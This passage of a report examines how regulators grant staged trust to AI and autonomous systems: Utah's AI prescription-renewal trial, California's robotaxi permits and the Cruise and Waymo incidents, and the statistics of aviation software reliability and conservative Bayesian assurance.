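Both figures also leave out the requests that the AI declined to renew. With those included, the first physician agreed with about 85% of all the AI's decisions (0.72 × 0.91 + 0.28 × 0.69 ≈ 0.85). In most of the additional disagreements, the AI was more cautious than the physician, which the state's slides describe as good. Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more medications. That might well help patients, but it would also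 reduce the caution that reassured the state. The agreement allows regular updates and does not require the count of reviewed cases to restart after an update.

### Agreement with physicians as a measure of safety

A high agreement rate is easy to reach when most requests are routine. If "overly cautious" means that physicians would have approved the request, they would have renewed roughly 74% of all requests in the published results (0.72 × 0.91 + 0.28 × 0.31). A program that approved every request, including the dangerous ones, would therefore have agreed with them about 74% of the time. Doctronic's system agreed with them about 85% of the time, and its improvement over 74% is a fairer measure of its judgement than the 91% figure alone.

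An agreement rate also treats all disagreements alike, though one about an antihistamine matters less than one about a blood thinner. The state has partly addressed this by asking how much harm each disagreement could have caused. About three months into the trial, the office reported in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that the disagreements ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". These ratings are more useful evidence than the agreement rate, but Doctronic supplied the analyses and its own physicians did the reviewing.

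The hardest problem is that the reviewing physician sees only what the AI collected. Suppose a hospital took a patient off a drug last month, and she doesn't mention it in the chat. The pharmacy record may still show an active prescription. The AI approves the renewal, the physician reads the AI's notes and approves it too, and the case is recorded as a success. Two reviewers would not catch the error if both relied on the same incomplete notes.

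The office examined this gap in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026). A full medical record could show recent blood tests, falling kidney function, a pregnancy or a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder, which matters if the patient takes an antidepressant. A pharmacy record does not reliably show any of these. The office considered requiring Doctronic to obtain the patient's record or offer a free telehealth appointment before renewing. It decided that Doctronic should recommend both, let patients decline, and record their reasons.

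The office had two main arguments for the softer rule. The first was that ordinary renewals often happen with little information too. Busy clinics approve requests from a queue, telehealth doctors renew drugs for patients whose earlier records they cannot see, and Utah pharmacists can give emergency refills without the prescriber's authorisation. The second was that a strict rule would exclude many people without a regular doctor, about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate. This seems a reasonable point about fairness, and it means the AI should be compared with ordinary practice, not ideal care. But the memorandum concedes that a patient's record matters most in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic's system deals with.

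The other argument was that the drug list already excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. This is less convincing, because the same memorandum calls for current laboratory results before patients can keep renewing apixaban and two similar drugs. It also calls for a blood test within 30 days of the first refill of the diuretic chlorthalidone, and proposes that the AI ask about bleeding before every refill of a blood thinner and pass any report of bleeding to a physician. These sensible precautions suggest that the original list was too broad for a system with so little information. The office has since removed flecainide and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills, from the list.

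When the AI disagrees with a physician, the AI may be right. In Doctronic's urgent-care study, expert reviewers preferred the AI's diagnosis in 36.1% of the cases where it differed from the clinician's. The agreement rate can therefore understate a system's quality as well as overstate it. A better test would give the AI invented patients with known dangers in their histories, including some who do not volunteer them, and count how many dangers it catches. Another would compare hospital visits over several months between patients who renewed through the AI and similar patients who renewed in the usual way.

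### Rare harms

In its three-month update, the office also reported that neither Doctronic nor the public had told it of any serious safety incident. If phase one ended with 250 patients and no serious harm, the rule of three would put the rate of serious harm below 3/250, or 1.2% of patients. Another 1,000 patients without serious harm in phase two would lower the limit to 3/1,250, or 0.24%. If the system then served 100,000 patients a year, a rate at that limit would mean 240 serious harms a year.

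The true rate is probably much lower, since most of the drugs on the list are fairly safe and most of the patients already take them. But the trial is too small to show this. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the state would need to review about 30,000 patients and find no serious harm. If it reviewed a 10% sample, as phase three allows, the AI would have to handle about 300,000 cases first, or about 600,000 with a 5% sample.

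The clean record from phase one is also limited because it reflects the AI and the physician together. If a physician stops a dangerous renewal, the count of incidents stays at zero. The useful measure of the AI alone is how many dangerous renewals it recommended, including any that never reached a patient. Phase two is the first test of the AI without a physician's prior approval. Reviews in that phase could reveal a bad decision quickly, but possibly after the patient has started taking the pills.

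Doctronic must report bad outcomes that it becomes aware of, but it may never learn of some. A patient who starts bleeding six weeks after a renewal will go to a hospital, which may not know that an AI was involved. Some people on blood thinners bleed even when every renewal is correct, so a few bad outcomes would not prove that the AI was at fault. The state would need a comparison group to tell whether it was, but according to the memorandum, nobody knows how the people who choose this service differ from other patients.

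The AI's risks should be weighed against the harm from lapsed prescriptions. The memorandum cites an estimate that failure to take medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the US. If an AI helps people keep taking drugs they need, it could prevent more deaths than its mistakes cause. After three months, however, the office had no robust evidence of benefits and had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases.

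### Outside checks, other pilots and the end of the first year

The state has begun an independent evaluation of Doctronic's reported data. An outside team that tested the system by attacking it found possible weaknesses, though the office judged that its safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. It proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for AI renewals. Companies in the program must now insure themselves against harm from AI decisions and may not broadly disclaim liability for it.

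Utah has extended the approach to riskier tasks. In October 2026 it approved three more pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medications without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). The program now covers another prescription service, August AI, along with acne treatment from Nolla and physical therapy from Expect Fitness. The state also signed contracts with two large health systems, University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health (Utah News Dispatch, 2026, *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes*). Legion was still planning its psychiatric pilot in early December (Constantin, 2026, *Legion Health raises $17M to let AI renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah*).

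Nolla's AI will diagnose patients and start treatment, which Doctronic's may not do, and the state has imposed stricter terms on it. Two independent physicians must approve every prescription in the first stage. A severe adverse event or critical system failure must be reported to regulators within 24 hours and automatically returns the system to full physician review. Doctronic's agreement lets the office end the trial at any time for any reason. The agreement also lapses if Doctronic fails to meet its obligations and cannot offer a plan that satisfies the office, or if the law changes and the parties cannot agree on new terms. But it does not automatically restore full physician review when a patient is harmed. Nolla's rule seems clearly better, because an office that has promoted a program may be slow to stop it.

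In its slides, the state also raises the possibility of eventually licensing medical AI somewhat like a physician, with a "digital residency" under state monitoring followed by continuing enforcement. Doctronic's trial could be an early version of such a residency, but only if its results influence what the system is allowed to do next.

The original 12-month term ran out in late October 2026. Doctronic could apply for an extension of up to a year, but the office says any continuation is its decision and not automatic. As of 24 October, the office had not posted a decision on its FAQ page. Doctronic must give the office a final report on harm to users, complaints and lawsuits within 30 days of the agreement's end.

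## California's permits for driverless cars

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides which companies may run driverless cars on the state's roads. As in Utah's prescription trial, companies start with human supervision and remove it in stages. California's rules also set a minimum amount of driving for each stage. The DMV has already had to take permits away from one company.

### Three permits

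The current rules date from 28 April 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets out the order. A company first tests its vehicles with a safety driver at the wheel, who can take over at any moment. It then tests them with nobody in the driver's seat, and only after that may it apply to deploy them commercially. Heavy vehicles, those of 10,001 pounds or more, need ten times as many miles as cars:

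| Permission | Cars and other light vehicles | Heavy vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless testing | 50,000 miles with a safety driver | 500,000 miles with a safety driver |
| Driverless deployment | Another 50,000 miles without one | Another 500,000 miles without one |
| Major change to a deployment permit | 25,000 test miles | 250,000 test miles |

The miles must cover the "operational design domain", the industry's term for a permission's scope: the places, road types, weather and hours in which the vehicle is supposed to work. A truck company can drive up to 400,000 of each 500,000 miles in other states.

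California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* also requires companies to submit a safety case showing that the system "does not pose an unreasonable risk" of accident, death or injury. The safety case must cover the software and hardware, cybersecurity and daily operations, including how the company trains its remote staff and investigates incidents. Much of this is evidence about the company's processes, which mileage alone can't provide. The DMV may ask outside experts to help review the safety case.

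The rules set no maximum number of crashes for any stage. The DMV must be satisfied that the risk is not unreasonable, but the law firm Covington points out that the rules never define "unreasonable risk". Like Doctronic's agreement in Utah, the rules specify how much evidence is required and let the regulator decide whether the results are good enough. That is easier to defend in California, because the regulator also receives a detailed argument.

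Robotaxi companies need separate permission from the state's utilities commission to carry paying passengers. In August 2026 the California Public Utilities Commission (2026) let Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, expand to new areas and use a new vehicle. The DMV had already approved both, and Waymo had been waiting for the commission's approval since January.

### Changes and penalties

A deployment permit has no expiry date. It lasts until the DMV suspends or revokes it or the company gives it up. Under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, however, a company needs an amended permit before it can do any of the following:

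- change the level of automation
- drive on a new type of road
- raise the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour
- enter a new geographic area
- remove a restriction listed on the permit, such as one on bad weather
- add a new make or model of vehicle
- change the days or hours of operation

Software updates are not on the list, although an update can change how a car drives more than an extra hour of service would. Leaving them out is reasonable because companies have to keep improving their software, and requiring 25,000 test miles before every update would delay safety fixes. But an update can also introduce a fault, and the state depends on the company's own checks to catch it.

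The DMV can respond to a problem by narrowing the permit. It can cut the number of cars, close off an area or type of road, shorten the hours, or require a safety driver in the car again. For more serious problems it can suspend or revoke the permit. It normally gives 30 days' notice before acting against a deployment permit, but it can act at once if the cars pose an "imminent hazard", if the company has misrepresented safety information, or if the driving system is under an open federal recall.

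Since July 2026, police officers have also been able to issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. The notices carry no fine under this rule, so they are mainly useful as evidence for the DMV.

### What 50,000 miles can show

Suppose a car drives 50,000 miles without an injury crash. If each mile counts as a trial, the rule of three gives an upper bound, with 95% confidence, of 3/50,000 injury crashes per mile, or 60 per million miles.

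The rate for human drivers is far below 60 per million miles. According to Waymo, it is about 6.71 on the San Francisco streets where the company operates and averages 3.77 across its five main areas. A clean 50,000 miles therefore can't rule out that the car is almost nine times as dangerous as the human drivers around it in San Francisco.

The test would also be easy to pass by luck. At San Francisco's human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, an average driver would average 0.34 injury crashes in 50,000 miles and would have none about 71% of the time. A car three times as dangerous would have none about 37% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that its rate was below the human rate, a car would need to drive about 450,000 miles without an injury crash.

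The first 50,000 miles are even weaker evidence because, as in Utah's first phase, the human supervisor may have prevented some of the harm. California partly deals with this by requiring companies to report every time a safety driver took over because the system had failed, as well as hard braking on faster roads. These events are much more common than injuries, so 50,000 miles provide better evidence of how often they happen.

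The mileage rule makes most sense as a minimum amount of practice, enough to expose a car that fails often. Evidence that a car is safer than a human driver has to come first from the safety case and later from the car's record in service.

### Waymo's record

Waymo has the most useful record of this kind. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company estimates that human drivers covering the same distance in the same places would have had 55 more crashes with a serious injury or death. That is a 95% reduction, which implies about three crashes instead of an expected 58. There were also 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury, roughly 183 instead of an expected 1,024.

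Three is a small count, so chance could have affected it. A standard 95% interval runs from about 0.6 to 8.8. Even at the top of that range, Waymo's rate would be 85% below the human one, if the human estimate is right.

Most of the difficulty is in estimating the crash rate of human drivers. Waymo starts with police crash reports and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. It then gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its own cars drive most, since crowded city streets have more crashes per mile than quiet suburbs. It also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes, so if two human drivers hit each other, both cars count. This is because a robotaxi's record would include that crash whichever of the two cars it was.

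Waymo also raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. People often don't tell the police about a crash, while Waymo must report even minor contact to federal regulators. Without this adjustment, the average human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, against Waymo's 0.67, and Waymo's rate would be about 74% lower than the human rate instead of 82% lower. Waymo does not apply the adjustment to serious injuries.

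Researchers working with Waymo have published the method in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. The largest peer-reviewed comparison there covers 56.7 million miles, and the newer figures apply the same method to almost five times as many. Work with the insurer Swiss Re provides a partial check using different data. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. Compared with drivers of recent car models, which have better safety features, the reductions were still 86% and 90%.

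### What critics dispute, and what the record can say about deaths

Quartz summarises several objections: Waymo drives only on urban roads that it has mapped in advance, severe crashes are too rare to give large counts, and much of the research comes from Waymo or its partners. The last objection is fair, but outsiders can check much of it because the crash reports are public and Waymo publishes its mileage and the data behind its adjustments. Carol Flannagan, a crash researcher at the University of Michigan, praised the attention to fair comparisons in a comment that Waymo (2026) published.

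Another difficulty is that the human average includes drivers who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Someone choosing between a robotaxi and a sober taxi driver would want a comparison with sober taxi drivers, but Waymo knows of no public data that would allow one. Waymo's cars also sometimes travel empty, so there is no one inside to injure in a crash. Empty cars can't explain most of the difference, because injuries to pedestrians, who are never inside the car, were 93% lower.

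The figures also combine every version of the software that Waymo has used without a driver. They are good evidence about how the company builds and releases cars, but a recent bad update would barely change them.

Despite those limits, the evidence seems strong that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than average human drivers on the same city streets. The gap is too large for any one of these objections to fully explain.

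The record is much weaker evidence about deaths. Waymo doesn't yet publish a separate comparison for them, because they are so rare that Waymo would need many more miles for a statistically significant result. Its category of serious crashes includes fatal ones, so the low total is encouraging. But a system could avoid most serious injuries while doing little to prevent deaths, and three crashes are too few to rule that out. Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it took the place of the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it took the place of the other driver. This is useful evidence about familiar kinds of fatal crash, but a simulation built from human crashes can't show what new kinds a machine might cause.

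### Cruise and the loss of a permit

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, was Waymo's main competitor in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her too. It stopped, but its software misread the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over to the kerb and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

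Cruise staff met the DMV the next day. According to the DMV, the staff showed a video that ended when the car first stopped, and the department learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise maintained it had played the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, later found that staff had intended to show everything and let the video "speak for itself". Poor internet connections interrupted the video, and employees who knew about the dragging didn't mention it.

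On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing with immediate effect. It said that the cars were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise kept its permit to test with safety drivers, so it was in effect back at the first stage.

Cruise soon stopped driverless service across the country and recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a collision. Its chief executive resigned. In 2024 the company paid a $1.5 million federal penalty for incomplete crash reports and a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting it had filed a false report. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business that December. The California Assembly Transportation Committee still lists Cruise as the only company to have lost both permits.

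Revocation worked fairly well in this case. One decision took a whole fleet off California's roads about three weeks after the crash. The state could act so quickly partly because it only had to conclude that it could no longer trust the company's account. It did not have to prove that the cars were more dangerous than human drivers, which a few million miles of data might not have settled.

The system's weakness was that the DMV needed another agency to tell it what the car had done. Without that help, Cruise might have kept its permits for much longer. Under the 2026 rules, each car must save at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision. Cruise's worst mistake came after the collision, so that data alone would not have shown it. But the DMV can also demand video and a full description of any incident, and a company that ignores the request can lose its permit.

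### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. By then Waymo's cars had driven well over 100 million miles without a human driver. The cars stopped in roads across the city that evening, and some stayed there. The Voice of San Francisco reported almost 1,600 stoppages.

The cars had a rule to treat junctions with dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but they sometimes first asked a remote worker to confirm what they saw. Stanford CIS, the university's centre for internet law, quotes Waymo's explanation that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions but that the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in these requests. A backlog formed, and cars waited for answers.

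A surge in requests from cars can overwhelm the remote workers who answer them. Suppose 20 workers can each answer one request a minute. On an ordinary day, with ten requests a minute, no car waits long. If the rate rises to 100, the queue grows by 80 every minute, and after ten minutes 800 cars are waiting. Each stopped car also blocks traffic, including other robotaxis.

Some of the cars blocked emergency services. San Francisco's mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that one was keeping a fire truck from an active fire, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). According to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, city dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times, and one of them waited 53 minutes on hold. Waymo later apologised to the city.

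Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. More ordinary mileage probably wouldn't have revealed it. The cars' requests for help had been manageable for millions of miles because they arrived at different times, and the power cut made them arrive together. The relevant test of this kind of correlated failure is a citywide power cut, and the cars had probably been through almost none. Crash statistics also don't count cases where a robotaxi blocks a fire truck.

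The 2026 rules address part of the problem. Companies must answer emergency calls within 30 seconds and order their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of a request. Those testing without drivers must report stalled cars every month, noting when several blocked traffic close together. They must also explain how they decide how many remote assistants to have available, but the rules set no minimum. Koopman argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake. That seems right for San Francisco, and a company could supply at least some of the proof by simulating thousands of simultaneous requests.

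### School buses

Another failure emerged outside California in autumn 2025, when schools in Austin and Atlanta found that Waymo's cars were driving past school buses that were letting children on or off. Drivers in most of the US must stop for these buses. The Austin school district had counted 19 cases by late November, largely thanks to cameras mounted on its buses. These cases would not have appeared in Waymo's injury figures unless a car had hit a child.

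After school bus violations, Waymo recalled 3,067 cars in December, which in practice meant changing their software. The recall covered software versions released from 20 August until 5 November, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*. Those dates suggest that an update introduced the fault or made it worse, although Atlanta's schools had recorded violations since May. In California, such an update would not have needed a new permit.

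Waymo had installed new software in all the cars by 17 November, before it filed the recall, but the violations continued. Education Week (2026) reported in January that Austin's count had reached 23. California's power to suspend cars under an open recall might have achieved little in this case, because Waymo had already installed the official remedy.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes a later case that involved a human mistake. An empty Waymo car stopped correctly for a bus in Austin on 12 January, then asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. Five other vehicles, with human drivers, also passed the bus.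 The case shows that asking a person can make a car less safe, which matters for any scheme that counts human backup as a safeguard.

### The freeway restriction

Waymo's published safety record leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven relatively little. On 11 November 2026, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways. Three of the cars had just entered a closed construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and another had apparently tried to get past a Highway Patrol traffic break, in which officers slow or hold back traffic. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the DMV called the freeway driving an "imminent hazard". Waymo then paused freeway trips throughout the US (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California ban*).

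This penalty is much narrower than the one Cruise received. Waymo can still serve city streets, where its record is strong, and has lost access only to the roads where it repeatedly put workers at risk. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the order applies to Waymo's permits for deployment and driverless testing, so the company can apparently still test on freeways with safety drivers.

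The DMV will lift the restriction when Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. The department should probably ask for more than another software update and an explanation. Waymo's cars had also driven into construction zones in May, and the restrictions and fixes that followed did not stop them from doing it again. A record of supervised trips past many different construction sites would be better evidence, especially if the DMV chose some of the sites.

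## Aircraft software and the amount a clean record can prove

Airliners depend on software to fly, and a serious enough fault could kill everyone on board. Aviation regulators therefore want the probability of a catastrophic failure of any one system to be at most one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour, which is so low that nobody expects one in the service life of an aircraft type.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even at the target rate of one in a billion, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of one such failure. Each aircraft has many critical systems, so a target ten times looser could mean several crashes. But test flying cannot verify a rate this low, so the industry has had to find other grounds for trusting its software.

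### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

Engineers would need about three billion failure-free flight hours to show with 95% confidence that a system meets the target, according to the rule of three. Logging those hours would take about 340,000 years with one aircraft flying day and night, or about 340 years with 1,000 aircraft.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long testers would have to wait to see a single failure. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, its average time to failure is 10 billion hours. Testers would wait an average of more than a million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli add that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

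Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for a tester who starts with no opinion about the software. If it has run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, it has a 50% chance of getting through the next 1,000. The tester must see a billion hours without a failure before the software has an even chance of running for a billion more. A tester with a good opinion of the software needs less evidence, but then nearly all the confidence comes from that opinion, not the test. In one version of their model, a tester who wants even odds of a million more hours after a 1,000-hour test must already have expected 999,000 hours before the test began.

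Fixing bugs during the test isn't enough to reach the aviation target, because common bugs show up early and rare ones stay hidden. Butler and Finelli used data from a program that failed on 98% of inputs after testers had removed one bug and on less than 0.1% after they had removed six. If that trend continued, the testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach that target, and the last of these would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the bugs each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

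Faster computers help, since engineers can now simulate very long tests. But Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observed, when they returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, that the main doubt then becomes whether the simulator and the program that checks the answers can be trusted.

### Redundancy and its limits

Engineers often make hardware extremely reliable by duplicating it. Suppose three computers vote on each output, and each is wrong once in a million runs. If they fail independently, at least two will be wrong on the same run about three times in a trillion. Independence is a reasonable assumption for parts that wear out, but three copies of one program have the same bugs.

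Some designers have therefore asked separate teams to write different programs for the same job. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. Versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason is that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that one team's program gets wrong is more likely to be one that another team's program gets wrong too. Ordinary testing may not expose these joint failures. If two versions fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would most likely show none.

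Redundancy still helps, but engineers can't simply multiply the failure rates. The same caution should apply when one AI model checks another, especially if both learned from similar data.

### What aviation regulators accept instead

According to *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022), Western civil aviation regulators accept evidence that the developer followed good practice and don't ask for statistical proof that software meets the target. The main guidelines are DO-178C, which Europe publishes as ED-12C.

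DO-178C requires more care when a failure would do more harm. At the strictest level, the developer must write down every requirement and link it to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. Suppose the thrust reversers, which help slow the aircraft after landing, must stay shut in flight. An inspector can trace that requirement to specific lines of code and tests. The developer must also show that the tests exercised the code thoroughly, including every condition that can change a decision. Someone other than the programmer must check much of the work.

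This process evidence is hard to turn into a failure rate. DO-178B, the previous version, states that existing methods of estimating software errors did not "yield results in which confidence can be placed" to the level required. Littlewood and Strigini objected that regulators demanded a failure rate, conceded that nobody could demonstrate it, and then accepted weaker evidence. They also calculated that if a development method has worked n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it works next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, that chance is 92%, which leaves an 8% chance that the eleventh product falls short.

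In 2011 they reported that some people had drawn the opposite lesson from their arithmetic and concluded that regulators are right not to ask for a number nobody can demonstrate. That is a fair defence of flying with such software, but not of believing that it meets the target. Airlines must also report serious incidents for analysis, so the industry learns from experience, and Bishop and colleagues note that accident rates have fallen for decades. Careful checks before service can still fail badly. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, give the example of the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

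British nuclear regulators ask for independent checks, including statistical tests, as well as evidence of good development. In the early 1990s, their guidelines told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands. About 30,000 trials without a failure could support a claim of that rate. The rest of a plant's safety had to come from separate protections. This seems a better model for AI than aviation's target, because it doesn't rely on an opaque system being nearly perfect.

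### Trained networks and learning assurance

No particular weights in a trained network correspond to a requirement such as "recognise the runway", so an inspector can't trace requirements to code. Measuring how much of the code the tests run doesn't help either. A simple network performs the same arithmetic on every input, so a single test runs all of the code and reveals little about how the network will handle the next input. Bishop and colleagues conclude that machine learning undermines the mature methods of checking software against its requirements. Developers then have to rely more on trials of the system's behaviour, which can't show that it meets aviation's target.

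The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed a substitute called learning assurance, which draws its process evidence from data and training instead of code. The developer defines the conditions in which the network will work, shows that the training and test data cover them, documents the training, and shows that the network performs well on data it has not seen. EASA described the approach in guidance in 2024, and in November 2025 it opened a consultation on its first proposed rules for trustworthy AI in aviation. These proposals focus on AI that assists people or works alongside them.

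Learning assurance should catch some common faults, such as a set of runway images with too few taken in fog. But performance on unseen data is still a test result, so the rule of three limits how low a failure rate it can demonstrate. A developer could follow the whole process and still be very far from demonstrating a rate of one failure in a billion hours.

### The miles a driverless car would need

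Driverless cars face a milder version of the same problem. In the US, about 1.09 people die for every 100 million miles that human drivers travel. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, calculated how far driverless cars would have to go without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were no worse:

3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover the required distance. Waymo's cars had driven almost that far by mid-2026, but mostly after the company had begun carrying passengers. A regulator therefore can't use the calculation to decide whether to allow the first passengers.

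It rests on the same assumptions as the rule of three and ignores everything engineers knew about the car before it reached the road. If they had good reasons to expect the car to be safe, leaving those reasons out makes the task look harder than it is.

### Adding prior knowledge conservatively

An assessor can include such knowledge by using Bayesian statistics. The assessor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and updates it as evidence arrives. But nobody can honestly supply a probability for every possible rate, so the assessor has to make up some details to complete the prior. If the system rarely or never fails in testing, those details can determine the answer.

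Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues introduced a solution called conservative Bayesian inference in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011). The assessor states only the beliefs she can defend, and the method then uses the most pessimistic prior that fits them.

Suppose she wants to know whether a vehicle's emergency braking monitor fails on no more than 1 trial in 1,000.

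1. **The partial belief.** Design reviews and simulations have made her 80% confident that the monitor fails on at most 1 trial in 10,000. She has no other opinion about its failure rate.
2. **The worst prior.** Her 80% could lie anywhere between zero and 1 in 10,000. The pessimistic choice is to put it all at exactly 1 in 10,000, because a good monitor would then sometimes fail, and a clean record would count for less in its favour. The other 20% goes just above 1 in 1,000. A monitor that barely misses the standard is the hardest kind of bad monitor to catch.
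3. **The evidence.** The monitor gets through 1,000 trials without failing. The good monitor would do this with probability 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905, and the bad one with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.368.
4. **The bound.** The probability that the monitor meets the standard is now at least (0.8 × 0.905)/(0.8 × 0.905 + 0.2 × 0.368) ≈ 0.91.

Her confidence has risen from 80% to at least 91%, whatever details she left out. She would need about 1,730 clean trials to reach 95%, compared with roughly 3,000 under the rule of three. If she had started only 20% confident, she would need about 4,800.

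In general, let θ be her initial confidence that the failure rate is at most ε, and let p be the rate she wants to rule out, with ε smaller than p. After n clean trials, her confidence that the rate is no more than p is at least:

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applies a version of this to the RAND problem. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles without a death, instead of RAND's 275 million. One who is only 10% confident needs 476 million. RAND's "95% confidence" means that cars worse than human drivers would have at most a 5% chance of passing the test, whereas the Bayesian figure is the probability that the cars are safe enough, given the assessor's prior beliefs and the test results.

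The theorem's weakest point for AI is its assumption that the starting belief is justified. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) suggest basing that belief on a simple safety system that can override the network, and on how often similar systems turned out to be free of faults. A driverless car may have such a safety system. A general-purpose language model usually has no simple override that could catch every serious mistake, and there are few long records of similar models. If a developer enters a starting belief of 90% without good evidence, the result is meaningless even though the formula is valid. The method also can't support a claim stricter than the assessor's goal. In the braking example, no amount of clean testing would show that the monitor fails less than 1 time in 10,000.

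The theorem also assumes that trials are independent, and a long clean record can mislead if they aren't. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) let the assessor doubt that assumption and found that clean trials can eventually lower her confidence. This can happen when failures may come in long spells. A monitor that fails independently on 1 trial in 10,000 has only a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 trials cleanly. One that fails on 1% of trials, but only in extremely long spells, could have almost a 99% chance. A very long clean run can therefore be evidence that the monitor is the worse one. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) adds that assuming independence makes little difference early in testing but can eventually give the most optimistic answer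 that the assessor's beliefs allow.

### Confidence bootstrapping

In their 2022 paper, Bishop and colleagues turned staged trust into a calculation called "confidence bootstrapping", the closest thing the practice has to a formal theory. An assessor uses a system's clean record so far to calculate its "confidence horizon", which is how much longer it can run before the chance of a mishap exceeds a chosen limit. She doesn't try to show that the system is safe for life.

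The calculation starts from the probability that the system has no dangerous fault. Evidence about the development process supports this kind of estimate better than it supports a particular failure rate, because careful development aims to remove faults altogether. If there is no dangerous fault, the system will never cause a mishap. If there is one, the assessor doesn't know how serious it is and so assumes the worst case, a fault mild enough to have stayed hidden so far but serious enough to cause a mishap soon.

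Suppose a mining company is 90% sure that its self-driving trucks have no dangerous fault. The trucks have run for a year without a mishap, and the company wants to run them for five more. The fault that would make five more clean years least likely has a 69% chance of staying hidden for the first year and a 16% chance of staying hidden for the next five. If any fault present is of this kind, the clean year raises the probability that there is no fault to 0.90/(0.90 + 0.10 × 0.69) ≈ 0.93. The probability of five more clean years is then at least 0.93 + 0.07 × 0.16 ≈ 0.94.

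The table shows how far ahead a clean record can justify operation if the assessor wants 95% confidence of no mishap:

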